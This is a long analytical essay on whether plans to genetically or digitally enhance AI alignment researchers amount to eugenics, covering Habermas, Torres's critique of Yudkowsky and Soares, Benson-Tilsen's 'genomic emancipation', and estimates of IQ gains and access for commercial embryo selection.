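The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas focused on the child's interests in *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003. A teenager can question how her parents raised her, reject their religion or give up the piano, but she cannot challenge a decision they made about her genes before she was born in the same way, because it is already part of her body. Habermas thinks she might not feel that she is the sole author of her own life. He also thinks that she and her designers could never be equals in the usual way, since they shaped her and she could not have shaped them.

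He makes an exception for preventing very serious diseases, because parents can reasonably assume that any child would agree to that. They cannot assume the same about being given a talent for mathematics.

Agar's comparison with upbringing suggests one answer, which is that children cannot undo everything their parents do to them after birth either. An 18-year-old cannot change their first language or what they were fed as a baby. Nor does anyone have a say in the genes they normally get by chance. Habermas would reply that parents have intentions for the child, whereas chance has none. That is a real difference, but a gift for mathematics does not force anyone to become a mathematician, and pushy parents can make a child miserable without genetic technology.

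The objection also applies better to editing than to embryo selection. Editing an embryo arguably alters a particular future person. When parents select among embryos, the chosen child has the genes her embryo had from the start, and a different choice would have led to a different child being born, so she would find it hard to say that her parents should have left her as she was.

The burden of expectation remains. Doron Blake and others from Graham's sperm bank grew up with it, although nobody had edited their genes. Agar's limits help a little, because parents who choose a trait that is useful in any life signal less about which life they want the child to lead. Habermas's concern is strongest when parents, or people who fund them, want a child for a particular job.

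### Adults, children and copies

Voluntary choice is most convincing as a defence when people choose to enhance themselves. In *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), Bostrom and Savulescu describe the transhumanist view as one on which people should be free to use enhancements to transform themselves. An adult who takes a safe drug to improve her memory fits this description. Procreative beneficence does not apply to her, and neither does Habermas's objection, since she can question the doctors and refuse. If the drug leaves her eggs unchanged, it does not affect heredity, and a definition of eugenics broad enough to include it would also include most of education. Duster's point about pressure can still apply, because if her employer expects everyone on the team to take the drug, her consent is weaker evidence that she wanted it.

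Parents make the choice for a future child. Defenders often call both this choice and an adult's choice to enhance herself "voluntary", which makes the parents' choice look easier to justify than it is. A woman's right to take risks with her own brain does not include a right to take the same risks with someone else's. The case for letting parents choose has to rest on their ordinary authority over children, as Agar says, and that authority has limits. Parents may send a child to a demanding school, but they may not enrol the child in a dangerous experiment because the results would be useful to the world. Until someone shows that germline editing is safe, it looks more like the experiment than the school.

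A copy made by whole brain emulation fits neither pattern. It remembers agreeing to the scan, so in one sense it is its own designer. Habermas's objection is somewhat weaker here, because the copy probably shares the values behind the decision. But the copy wakes up in a situation the original never experienced. It may depend completely on whoever owns the computer, and it may change its mind. Consent given before the scan cannot settle whether the copy may stop working, or who has the right to switch it off.

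Copying researchers also removes the variety that liberal eugenics depends on. Agar trusted parents because there are many of them and they want different things. Someone who runs a thousand copies of one admired researcher has chosen them all by a single standard. Sparrow invented his world of clones to embarrass defenders of enhancement with an absurd consequence of their position, but some advocates of copying the best researchers plan something close to it.

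## Does the charge fit plans to enhance alignment researchers?

A month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Torres (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of promoting a new kind of eugenics. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that their book hides what they really want. This charge against two people is easier to check than the earlier one by Gebru and Torres, which covered seven movements.

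### Torres's argument

The essay, which Truthdig published, makes its case in roughly five steps:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to prevent superintelligence forever. They want people to build it once somebody knows how to control it.
2. They expect a controlled superintelligence to bring about a utopia, with immortality, uploaded minds and settlements across space.
3. Posthumans would inhabit this utopia. Our own species would lose its power and eventually disappear.
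4. Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans as part of "humanity", so they would not call it human extinction if *Homo sapiens* died out and left posthuman successors.
5. They therefore accept the replacement of our species by beings they consider better. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and thinks it more extreme than the old kind, which aimed to improve the human species and not to replace it.

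The fourth step uses a distinction from the academic literature on extinction between "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, and "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction, although most readers of a book about everyone dying will assume that its authors want to save *Homo sapiens*.

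Torres has good evidence for the first step. In a footnote to a 2024 report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said it would be "tragic" never to build smarter-than-human systems, and that humanity should build them only after learning how to do so safely. But Torres also writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", which is hard to reconcile with their plan to stop AI development and give enhanced researchers years or decades to work. The institute also stated its view in a public report, so it was not keeping it secret.

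The later steps depend on things Yudkowsky has said in interviews. Torres claims that both men accept the replacement of our species but offers no similar remarks by Soares, so the evidence applies only to Yudkowsky.

### What Yudkowsky said about replacing humans

In November 2024, Yudkowsky spoke with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (summarized in a blogger's notes, *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, 2024). He said he did not mind the idea of a better organism replacing him, but feared that "the organism won't be better". Torres takes this as proof that our species doesn't matter to Yudkowsky. The remark does show that he would accept some successors, but not what would make them better.

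Yudkowsky was more explicit with Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity. He imagined superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. If sacrificing all of humanity were "the only way, and a reliable way" to create them, he said, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He added that this is not the choice we face. Torres reports this caveat but then says Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, though the quotation does not include the word "happily".

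Even without that word, his answer should trouble people who might otherwise support his plans. Many moral views forbid killing everyone alive for the sake of happier successors, however many there would be. An answer to a hypothetical question can reveal what someone values most, and Yudkowsky's puts the existence of such minds above the survival of people alive today. But it does not show that he is working towards that sacrifice. He has spent years trying to stop a technology he thinks would kill everyone for nothing.

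Torres does not say which conversation with Faggella this was. It was probably the interview in The Trajectory's episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, subtitled "Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway". A podcast directory dates the episode to 24 January 2025, which fits Torres's statement that the exchange followed the one with Wolfram. If this was the conversation, Torres had come across an interview about enhancing humans but left the subject out of the essay.

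The remark about children is older. It comes from a question-and-answer session after Yudkowsky's 2023 appearance on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Much of the session was about disaster. According to *Full Transcript*, a corrected version of the recording, the hosts asked how an AI without a body could kill people, why it wouldn't just leave the Earth, and what OpenAI should do. *Transcript*, an earlier version, also lists the topic of what a distant future would look like if humanity survived. Yudkowsky was describing that future when he talked about children.

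He said he had "basic moral questions" about whether humans should have human children once they could have transhuman ones. He could see the case for letting an existing person accept eternal youth and refuse brain upgrades, but deliberately having an unenhanced child seemed different to him. He compared it to having "a very crippled child" when the parents could just as easily have had a child who was not disabled.

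Torres calls the language deeply offensive, and the essay's summary of the remark is fair. Yudkowsky was thinking aloud about a technology that nobody has, and he framed it as a question, but he still described ordinary children as damaged compared with the best available alternative. The reasoning resembles Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best prospects. It also treats disability as the obvious example of a bad outcome, a view many disabled people reject.

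Torres is less fair about another remark from the same session. The essay twice quotes Yudkowsky as suggesting that we "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. Torres also reproduces a longer passage, in which Yudkowsky first wonders whether there is "enough real sentiment in people" to do this. He seems to have meant that people might love the Earth enough to move away and preserve it. Torres omits Yudkowsky's next words, about keeping the Earth a park far into the future. "Clear" is still an ominous verb, and Yudkowsky did not say what would happen to anyone who wanted to stay.

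These remarks support part of Torres's conclusion. Yudkowsky hopes for a future that belongs mainly to posthumans, and he doubts that people in it should have ordinary children. But he would apparently let living people stay as they are, with their youth restored, whereas Torres writes that our species would be "ultimately eliminated". A species can end because someone kills its members, or because they choose over many generations to become something else. People who object to both have a much stronger complaint about the killing.

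The word "eugenics" fits the remark about children much better than it fits the rest. Yudkowsky was asking which children people ought to have, as eugenicists did. A population of software minds has no genes, so "digital eugenics" works only as an analogy. It draws attention to a shared belief that some kinds of beings are better and ought to fill the future.

### What the essay implies for enhanced researchers

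In the essay, Torres attacks the future that Yudkowsky hopes alignment will make possible, but doesn't discuss enhancing people to solve alignment. Still, if enhanced researchers succeeded, they would remove the main obstacle to Yudkowsky's posthuman utopia, so someone who finds that utopia abhorrent has a reason not to support enhancing them.

This is weaker than it looks, because people can want alignment solved for other reasons. A parent who expects superintelligence to arrive regardless may just want her children to survive it. An AI that did what humanity intended could also protect people who want to remain human. What happened next would depend on who controlled the AI. Someone who objects to Yudkowsky's hopes has a good reason to keep that control away from him and those who share them, but would have the same reason if unenhanced researchers solved the problem.

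Torres's second argument is that the plan would fail even if everyone's motives were pure, because nobody could ever make a superintelligence controllable. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable one would probably kill everyone. A superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so a guarantee that every future version will be safe would be what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls a "perpetual safety device", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

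If that is right, making researchers cleverer is pointless, just as no engineer is clever enough to build a perpetual motion machine. But physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would violate well-tested laws of thermodynamics, and nobody has established a comparable law about AI, so the comparison gives little reason to believe the conclusion. Enhanced researchers might also prove Yampolskiy right, which would strengthen the case for the permanent ban that Torres wants.

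The phrase "digital eugenics" would be quite a good fit for the proposals to copy admired researchers. Copying is a digital mind's equivalent of reproduction, so choosing whom to copy resembles Muller's plan to choose outstanding fathers. Torres, however, mentions uploaded minds only as inhabitants of the utopia.

Other critics have also said more about the beliefs behind the plan than about the plan itself. Some direct objections come from readers of the forums where proponents publish. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought enhancement would take too long and that working directly on AI was more sensible. The commenter also feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans, because people are prone to tribalism and strong emotion, and intelligence gives them more power to act on these tendencies. Another commenter feared that discussing eugenics again would make the forum less welcoming.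 That is a reasonable concern for moderators, but it doesn't affect whether enhancement would work or whom it would wrong.

The first commenter suggested that, as a safeguard, charities offering free cognitive enhancement could require recipients to accept a moral enhancement too, perhaps one that increased their empathy. The offer would be voluntary, but someone would have to decide what counts as a better character, as the commenter recognised. Poorer people would have to accept that decision to get what richer people could buy without conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to judge character when they picked people who were already "visibly altruistic". Taking more care to avoid creating dangerous geniuses means making more of these judgements.

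### Why "nobody was forced" is not enough

Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* is the fullest reply from a proponent. He wants a sharper break with the past than liberal eugenics offers. He says eugenics went about as badly as it could have, and that people developing reprogenetics need to understand why before they can promise to avoid its abuses.

He rejects the idea that coercion was the whole problem. Suppose a government paid light-skinned people to have children. The policy would force nobody and stop nobody else from having a family, yet it would plainly be wrong. So would a popular campaign to shame poor people out of having children, even if the government took no part.

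In his view, coercion usually followed from other goals. Eugenicists wanted to get rid of disease, reduce the cost of caring for people, or create a racial utopia, and they thought these goals important enough to justify force. Goals for a whole population are especially likely to lead to harsh policies, because changing a population takes a lot of power. The harm to one person also seems small when an official weighs it against a benefit to millions.

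Some eugenicists kept their policies after losing their original reasons for them. Geneticists discovered that healthy people carry many of the recessive genes that cause inherited disorders, so sterilising only those who had a disorder would hardly change the gene pool. Benson-Tilsen notes that a eugenicist could then defend sterilisation by saying it spared society the burden of unwanted children.

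He looks for what all these people had in common and arrives at what he calls the "Eugenical Maxim". It goes roughly as follows:

1. For every future child, some traits are Good to be born with and others are Bad.
2. There will be a great many children, so the combined effect of their traits is extremely important.
3. We should therefore use the available tools, as far as possible, to give children Good traits and not Bad ones.

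Eugenicists disagreed about which traits were Good, whom they were good for, which tools to use, how far to go and who "we" were. Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger lies in the "we", because anyone who accepts the third step assumes that their own group's judgement should decide what everyone's children are like.

This account fits the history better than a definition based on force. It covers Laughlin's sterilisation law, but also Singapore's incentives and Graham's sperm bank, for which Graham chose donors who fit his own idea of a good father. It even covers the Geneticists' Manifesto, whose signers wanted parents to choose freely but had already agreed on the traits they hoped to spread.

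The definition may cover too much. Many countries add folic acid to flour because it prevents spina bifida, a serious defect of the spine. Their governments have decided that a trait is bad for children to be born with, and they act on that judgement with a tool that reaches nearly everyone. Hardly anyone would call that eugenics. Benson-Tilsen could answer by limiting the Maxim to choices about genes and about who has children, but he would then have to explain why a shared judgement about birth defects is dangerous only when it guides those choices.

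### Genomic emancipation

Benson-Tilsen would like children to be healthy, intelligent, kind, wise and creative, and he thinks such traits may even be objectively good. But he denies that this entitles anyone to spread them. When people ask who decides what "good" means, he says a eugenicist answers "Someone", while he answers "No one". He thinks each person should decide for themselves, and parents should decide for their future children, who cannot.

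He calls this view "genomic emancipation" and explains it by comparison with an imaginary movement called "euphemics". Euphemicists believe that there are Good and Bad things to say. They argue that because people talk constantly, what people say matters a great deal, so society should use every available tool to make them say Good things. This reasoning leads to a Ministry of Truth, though it sounds sensible at first. We can believe that some statements are true and others false and still reject euphemics, because censors make mistakes, power corrupts them, and people often find better ideas by arguing.

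The comparison with free speech gives a good reason to distrust a central authority, but it gives less support to the authority of parents, because free speech lets people choose their own words, while genomic emancipation lets parents choose someone else's genes. Nobody can undo that choice once the child is born, whereas people can answer a bad speech. Benson-Tilsen replies that chance can also harm a child without consent, and that parents are the best available stewards. That may be right, but the speech analogy doesn't support that claim about parents.

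The geneticist Ewan Birney opposes even that much parental power. In *Why using genetic risk scores on embryos is wrong*, he says that society should not let parents make such fundamental choices about their children's attributes without an extremely good reason. He wants the ethics settled through a social process in which scientists have no special authority. Benson-Tilsen would worry that such a process produces the kind of collective judgement that the Maxim requires. Yet leaving everything to parents is also a collective decision, and children have to live with the results.

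Benson-Tilsen proposes rules to stop a shared idea of good traits from creeping back in:

- Governments may give every couple a voucher for reprogenetics, but not one that pays only for, say, avoiding autism.
- Clinics should let parents choose individual traits, because a clinic that offers only a single "health index" has already made most of the decisions.
- Genetic counsellors should explain the options without steering parents, and clinics should keep parents' choices private.
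- Scientists should publish their methods and governments should prevent monopolies, so that no single company can control what large numbers of children are like.
- Society should listen especially carefully to people whose parents chose their genes.

He also suggests that a community of people with a trait might regulate choices about it. Deaf people, for example, could vote on whether to ban parents from deliberately having a deaf child. He admits that this conflicts with leaving the decision to parents.

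A reader of a companion essay pointed out a weakness in the last rule on the list. Parents who wanted an obedient child might choose genes for conformity, and that child would be less likely to complain about their choice. Benson-Tilsen answered that clinics should refuse such requests and that most probably would. He added that nobody knows how to create an extremely obedient child, and it may never be possible.

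He acknowledges ways the technology could make things worse. If reprogenetics worked well, an authoritarian government would have more reason to impose it. Parents who used it would grow accustomed to the idea that influencing a child's genes is important, and the public would learn that genes affect many traits. Racists have long hoped that people who accept this will accept their policies too. He wants supporters of reprogenetics to reject that reasoning openly and not excuse bad behaviour on their own side.

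### Competing for an advantage

Parents acting freely can still harm each other, and Benson-Tilsen uses height as an example. A very tall man may have an advantage over shorter men, but if all parents chose sons who were 6 feet 8 inches tall, none of the sons would stand out and many might have health problems. Economists call such an advantage positional because it depends on how a person compares with others. Benson-Tilsen asks parents not to seek such advantages, partly because a damaging race would give governments a reason to restrict everyone's choices.

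A reader objected that he had ruled out every plausible way to prevent such a race. He opposed state intervention, steering by counsellors, and social pressure over particular choices, which he wanted to be private. That left only an appeal to parents' consciences. The reader doubted that this would work and gave examples of similar races, including one in which a 13-year-old in China spent about 14 hours a day at school.

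Benson-Tilsen agreed that the problem was significant and said his own answers did not satisfy him. "Maybe there does have to be some kind of ban", he wrote, although he disliked the idea. He tentatively preferred strong professional standards. Most clinics would refuse to make a child extremely tall, and parents who insisted would have to travel further and pay more, which would work like a tax on cigarettes. He also suggested a referendum in which a ban would need the support of 95 per cent of voters. In his essay, he had already made an exception to his rule on social pressure, allowing people to disapprove of extremely tall sons.

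This is a substantial concession. If every clinic refused a service, he would take that as strong evidence that nobody should provide it. But a profession, like a government, can hold a single idea of good traits. History gives less reason for confidence in doctors' shared judgement, because doctors sat on the courts that ordered sterilisations in Nazi Germany, and many American doctors supported eugenics.

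Intelligence is partly positional too. A child who does better in an entrance exam takes a place from someone else, but a scientist who discovers a vaccine helps people who could never have discovered it. Benson-Tilsen's hopes depend on the second kind of benefit. The same reader worried that countries might take reckless risks to raise intelligence for power or status, which would be a serious problem for a plan meant to protect humanity from reckless competition over AI.

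### Children with a job to do

The essay defends reprogenetics as a way to empower parents and children. It does not mention that Benson-Tilsen also wants more brilliant people because he thinks they would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Preventing extinction is a collective goal, so this second reason is hard to reconcile with his warning that people should not pool their reproductive aims into collective goals "unless absolutely necessary".

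The enhancement-first proposal comes close to the Eugenical Maxim. Intelligence is the Good trait, and its combined effect matters enormously because everyone's survival may depend on it. Researchers and their funders want to spread it. Benson-Tilsen's survey of methods sets a population-level goal of creating many people far more intelligent than almost anyone who has ever lived. He avoids the Maxim's last step only if he really leaves the choice to parents.

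He himself gives a reason why that could become difficult. Among the attitudes that led to eugenic abuses, he lists the belief that the future of a country or the world is at stake, and he says urgency can make people abandon their liberal principles. The eugenicists he has in mind feared changes in the population, and his fear of AI may be better founded. But someone who believed that everyone would die without enough geniuses would be under great pressure to make sure parents produced them.

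He has several possible answers, and the best is one he gives himself. He says people may hope reprogenetics will benefit society as long as they do not push parents' choices in "the right direction". Governments already pay for mathematics lessons partly to get more engineers, but they do not force any pupil to become one, and most pupils benefit from the lessons anyway. In the same way, a funder could develop a method of raising intelligence, offer it to parents, and hope that some of the children will choose to work on alignment.

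This answer works only if the funder would accept an inconvenient result. Benson-Tilsen says he has met many people who are lukewarm about raising their future child's intelligence or against it. If most parents used the technology to prevent heart disease and ignored IQ, genomic emancipation would have succeeded even though the plan to solve alignment had failed. A funder who then offered a bonus for choosing intelligence would break Benson-Tilsen's rule about vouchers. Funders also influence parents' choices earlier, when they decide which traits scientists should learn to change first.

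He could also point out that people have always had children for mixed reasons, such as wanting an heir, a worker for the farm, or a companion for an older child. In 2000 an American couple used IVF and genetic testing to have a son, Adam Nash, and doctors used his umbilical-cord blood to treat his sister's fatal disease. Critics complained that his parents had created him as a tool. The usual reply draws on Immanuel Kant's rule against treating a person *merely* as a means. Adam's parents could need his help and also love him for himself.

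The reply is persuasive for Adam Nash, but children born to solve alignment would be in a different position. Doctors collected the blood at his birth from an umbilical cord he no longer needed, so he had done what his parents hoped before he could know about it. Alignment research would take up much of an adult life. The child might grow up knowing that strangers had paid for the technology because they wanted people like her to save the world. She could then feel that choosing another career, such as playing the cello, meant letting everyone die.

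Some rules would reduce that burden. The organisations that fund reprogenetics could, for example, stay out of the children's education and careers and promise never to try to recruit them. These rules follow from genomic emancipation, though they would make the plan less likely to achieve its purpose.

The remaining answer is that preventing extinction is a case in which pooling reproductive goals is "absolutely necessary". This is the most dangerous answer, because supporters of compulsory sterilisation used similar reasoning. In *Buck v. Bell*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a nation that may ask its best citizens to die for the public good can surely ask a smaller sacrifice of others. Someone also has to decide what counts as an emergency, and the people most convinced that there is one already support the plan.

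Even if the danger is real, the exception may not apply. Yudkowsky and Soares treat enhancement as only one of several options, and genetic enhancement can help only if AI development stops or proves slow. With that much time, it would be hard to argue that society had no choice but to direct who is born.

This objection applies more strongly to the "crack team" that Yudkowsky and Soares describe than to Benson-Tilsen's plan for wide access, because a team needs people who will do a particular job. If its members volunteered as adults, from a large population whose parents had chosen enhancement for their own reasons, the team would be no more eugenic than a university physics department. But if the organisers arranged for the members to be born, they would have decided which traits were Good and had children produced to match, for the benefit of everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares do not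 say which arrangement they mean.

### Does it help to enhance adults instead?

Most of this does not apply to an adult who takes a treatment to improve her own mind. The Eugenical Maxim concerns the traits children are born with, and nobody is born because of her decision. She can learn what the job involves before she agrees, and quit if she changes her mind. Even Yudkowsky, in his remarks on Bankless, treats adults differently, since he would let a living person refuse upgrades he thinks a child perhaps ought to have.

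A collective goal is also much less troubling when adults choose to serve it. We admire volunteers who test a vaccine during an epidemic, but we would think very differently of someone who had a child to enrol it in the trial. The charge of eugenics in its historical sense therefore mostly fails for consenting adults, although junior researchers could still face unfair pressure and people could disagree about who should get the treatment first.

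However, Benson-Tilsen considers enhancing adults much less promising than germline engineering, which involves choosing the genes of people who do not yet exist. If he is right, proponents cannot use adults' consent to defend a plan that relies on children whose genes others chose.

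## How far could selection raise intelligence, and who would get it?

Embryo selection is the only method of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. Several American companies score a couple's IVF embryos for predicted intelligence. The charge of elitism depends partly on how many IQ points this service adds and who can get it.

### Working out the gain

If a couple implant the embryo with the highest polygenic score for intelligence, the average gain is roughly:

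expected gain in IQ points ≈ E(n) × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos. E(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation of IQ is 15. The term r² is the share of a population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. We halve it because embryos with the same parents have only about half as much genetic variation as the population.

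Suppose a couple have ten embryos and the score predicts 5 per cent of the variation (r² = 0.05):

1. Half of 0.05 is 0.025, and the square root of that is 0.158.
2. Multiplying by 15 gives 2.4 points, the typical spread in predicted IQ among the couple's embryos.
3. Multiplying by 1.54 gives a gain of about 3.7 points.

A score that predicted 16 per cent would give about 6.5 points, so tripling the score's accuracy would less than double the gain. Adding embryos helps even less. With the better score, a couple would gain about 11 points from a hundred embryos and 14 from a thousand.

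These gains are relative to an embryo picked at random from the same couple, not to the average child, and they are averages. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, which means that if a couple chose the higher-scoring of two embryos, it would turn out to be the more intelligent person only about 62 times in 100.

### Why real gains are smaller

The formula works only if r² measures what the genes themselves do. Researchers build scores by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people, and some variants look helpful only because they are common in prosperous families. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings, who grew up in the same home.

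The historian Emily Merchant says in UC Davis Letters and Science Magazine that the latest genetic score for educational attainment accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Genetic scores for intelligence seem to lose less of their predictive power among siblings.

The formula also assumes that the best embryo becomes a baby, but many transfers fail. If each embryo had a 50% chance of becoming a baby and the couple transferred them one at a time, from highest score to lowest, the average gain from ten embryos would fall by about a quarter. Ten is also optimistic, since a typical cycle yields about five viable embryos. Some couples will also choose an embryo with a lower predicted IQ to avoid a high risk of disease.

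Couples tend to resemble each other in intelligence. If this is because they carry similar genes, their embryos will differ less, and selecting among them will raise intelligence less.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev describes a stranger problem in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. When researchers separated the effects of people's own genes on cognitive ability from the effects associated with their parents' genes, they found a correlation of about −0.59 between the two. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's cognitive ability when the child carries them tend to lower it when a parent carries them. Gusev thinks some unknown bias is probably distorting the results, and that researchers understand polygenic scores less well than they think.

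### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They estimated a gain of 4.2 IQ points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, 18.8 from the best of a hundred and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. They assumed that predicted IQ among a couple's embryos typically has a spread of 7.5 points, which implies a genetic score that predicts half of all variation in IQ. No existing score predicts nearly that much, so their estimates show what a nearly perfect score could do. They expected selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

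The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated a lower ceiling in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* by counting only common genetic variants, the kind that most polygenic scores use.

In a 2019 paper in *Cell*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues made the first influential estimate using the much weaker scores available at the time. They put the gain from a typical IVF cycle at about 2.5 IQ points. They also tested their method on height, using large families whose children had grown up. In most of these families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

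Gusev extended the method by simulating 100,000 families, following the model in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021). He assumed the highest accuracy he thought such a score could ever reach among siblings, and found a gain of 6 points. That is smaller than the average difference of 8 points between two tests that the same person takes a month apart, but the comparison makes the gain look less impressive than it is, because testing errors cancel out over many children and a real gain does not.

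The largest recent claim comes from Nucleus Genomics, a New York company whose founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a model on 18 September 2026 that he said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who skipped the test would not deliberately implant the lowest-scoring embryo, and the gain over an average embryo is half as large, as the company acknowledges in its white paper.

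| Estimate | Share of variation in IQ predicted | Average gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50%, for a nearly perfect score | 11.5 points |
| Gwern, 2016–17 | 33%, a ceiling for common variants | about 9 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | about 4%, implied by their result | about 3 points |
| Gusev | 14%, a ceiling based on siblings | about 6 points |
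| Nucleus, 2026 | 19%, by the company's own account | about 7 points |

Nucleus's arithmetic is correct, since putting 0.19 into the formula gives 7.1 points. But the 0.19 is doubtful because it seems to exceed Gusev's ceiling. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using a reasoning test of only 13 questions. Because such a short test is unreliable, the company adjusted its figure upwards.

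The adjustment raises the estimated gain considerably. Herasight, a rival company, also tested its score on UK Biobank siblings, and its results imply a gain of 5.8 points from selecting among ten embryos before a similar adjustment and 7.4 after it. Some adjustment is reasonable, since parents care about their child's ability, not a score on a short quiz. But it relies on the assumption that whatever the quiz measures consistently is general intelligence.

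Outsiders cannot fully check either result, because Herasight has kept the details of its score secret for commercial reasons. Published scores had predicted at most about 10 per cent of the variation, which would give no more than 5 points from ten embryos. In 2025 researchers studying a different group of siblings also found a larger loss of accuracy within families than Herasight did.

The American advertising industry's watchdog examined some of Nucleus's claims in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, it found that the company had not shown that its test could reliably pick out the most intelligent of several embryos, and it recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could. Nucleus said it would appeal. The decision was published a week before the new model came out, so it does not cover that model. The finding is also compatible with an average gain of several points, because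 a score can improve the odds of choosing a more intelligent embryo without reliably identifying the most intelligent one.

Doctors are more sceptical. Freedom Bunker reports that committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "nascent and unproven" in December 2025 and said clinics should not yet use it. Nobody has followed children selected for intelligence until they were old enough to take an adult IQ test, so every figure in the table is a prediction.

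### How far is that from von Neumann?

Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points above average. A gain of seven points would cover one fifteenth of that. Starting with gifted parents would help only partly, because their children tend to score closer to the average than the parents do. If both parents had an IQ of 145 and genes accounted for 60 per cent of the variation, their children would average about 127, and selection might raise that to 134.

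A small average gain has a bigger effect at the extremes. Among 10,000 children, we would expect 13 or 14 to have an IQ above 145. If selection raised all of them by seven points, there would be about 57. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, imagining a tool that makes a child three times as likely to get into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His figure is plausible for a child whose chances were tiny to begin with, even though the average gain in intelligence would be small. If many parents bought the same tool, their children would compete for the same places.

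These arguments don't help much with alignment. By the same bell curve, roughly ten million people alive today have an IQ above 145. Recruiting and training some of them would be quicker than raising a few more. A method that mostly adds people within the present human range cannot produce the people smarter than Einstein that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

Shulman and Bostrom showed that repeated selection might raise intelligence further. With their nearly perfect score, choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and doing so for ten generations could raise it by up to 130. At seven points a round, reaching Benson-Tilsen's target would take 15 rounds, or nearly 400 years at the usual interval between generations. It would actually take more rounds, because each one reduces the genetic variation available to the next.

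Laboratories might shorten those centuries by making eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells and combining them to produce new embryos for the next round. Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs, but doing this safely in humans is much harder, and repeating it many times would give errors more chances to build up. Screening companies also want laboratory-made eggs because each couple would have more embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly, the philosopher who wrote "Defending eugenics" and now works for Herasight, calls the technique a priority.

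Editing would have to change many genes at once. Even the common variants with the largest known effects change IQ by only a fraction of a point. If each edit added 0.3 points, which is generous, a laboratory would need 350 successful edits to add 105. It would also need to know which variant in each stretch of DNA causes the effect, whereas a score can use any nearby variant. The first known gene-edited babies, born in China in 2018, had edits aimed at one gene, and some of their cells apparently lacked the intended change. Anomaly says that editing many genes together "may be quite a few years away".

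Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up that far either. Researchers have estimated them from people within the normal range, and no one has carried all the favourable variants at once. Animal breeding gives proponents some encouragement, since chickens bred for meat now grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s. But many of them have weak legs and failing hearts, and breeders could discard the birds that went wrong.

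### Who can buy it

Nucleus began selling its embryo service in June 2025 for $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By November it was charging $8,999 to analyse up to 20 embryos, according to *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025) in the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα. Parents must also pay for IVF, which often costs more than $15,000 per cycle in the United States. So the early customers will mostly be rich, or already having IVF for another reason.

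The number of people who have used it is harder to find out. Sadeghi told reporters that an advertising campaign in the New York subway had raised sales by 1,700 per cent, but he could not say whether any couple had used the results to choose a child. The posters read "IQ is 50% genetic". That is a common estimate of how much of the variation in IQ within a population is genetic, but parents can select only on the part that a genetic score predicts.

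The company had raised about $32 million by January 2025. Its backers include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, the investment firm of Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, and the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan. Thiel's earlier support for Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind fits Gebru and Torres's claim about shared billionaire funders. Sadeghi linked the company's work to AI in his announcement: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." But he sells to any parents who can pay, and nothing suggests he is trying to produce alignment researchers.

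Access also depends on the law. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for fatal or very serious conditions. The United States has no such limit on testing, but Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* warns that fertile couples who have IVF only to score their embryos also reduce their chances of having a healthy baby. IVF raises the risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy and of premature birth, and taking cells from an embryo for testing may cause other problems.

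The test does not work equally well for everyone who can afford it. Researchers have built most scores from the DNA of people of European ancestry. The variants in a score are often markers that lie near the variants that affect the trait, and a marker that predicts the trait in one population may not predict it in another. According to Merchant, the education score that accounts for 15 per cent of the variation among white Americans accounts for almost none among people of color.

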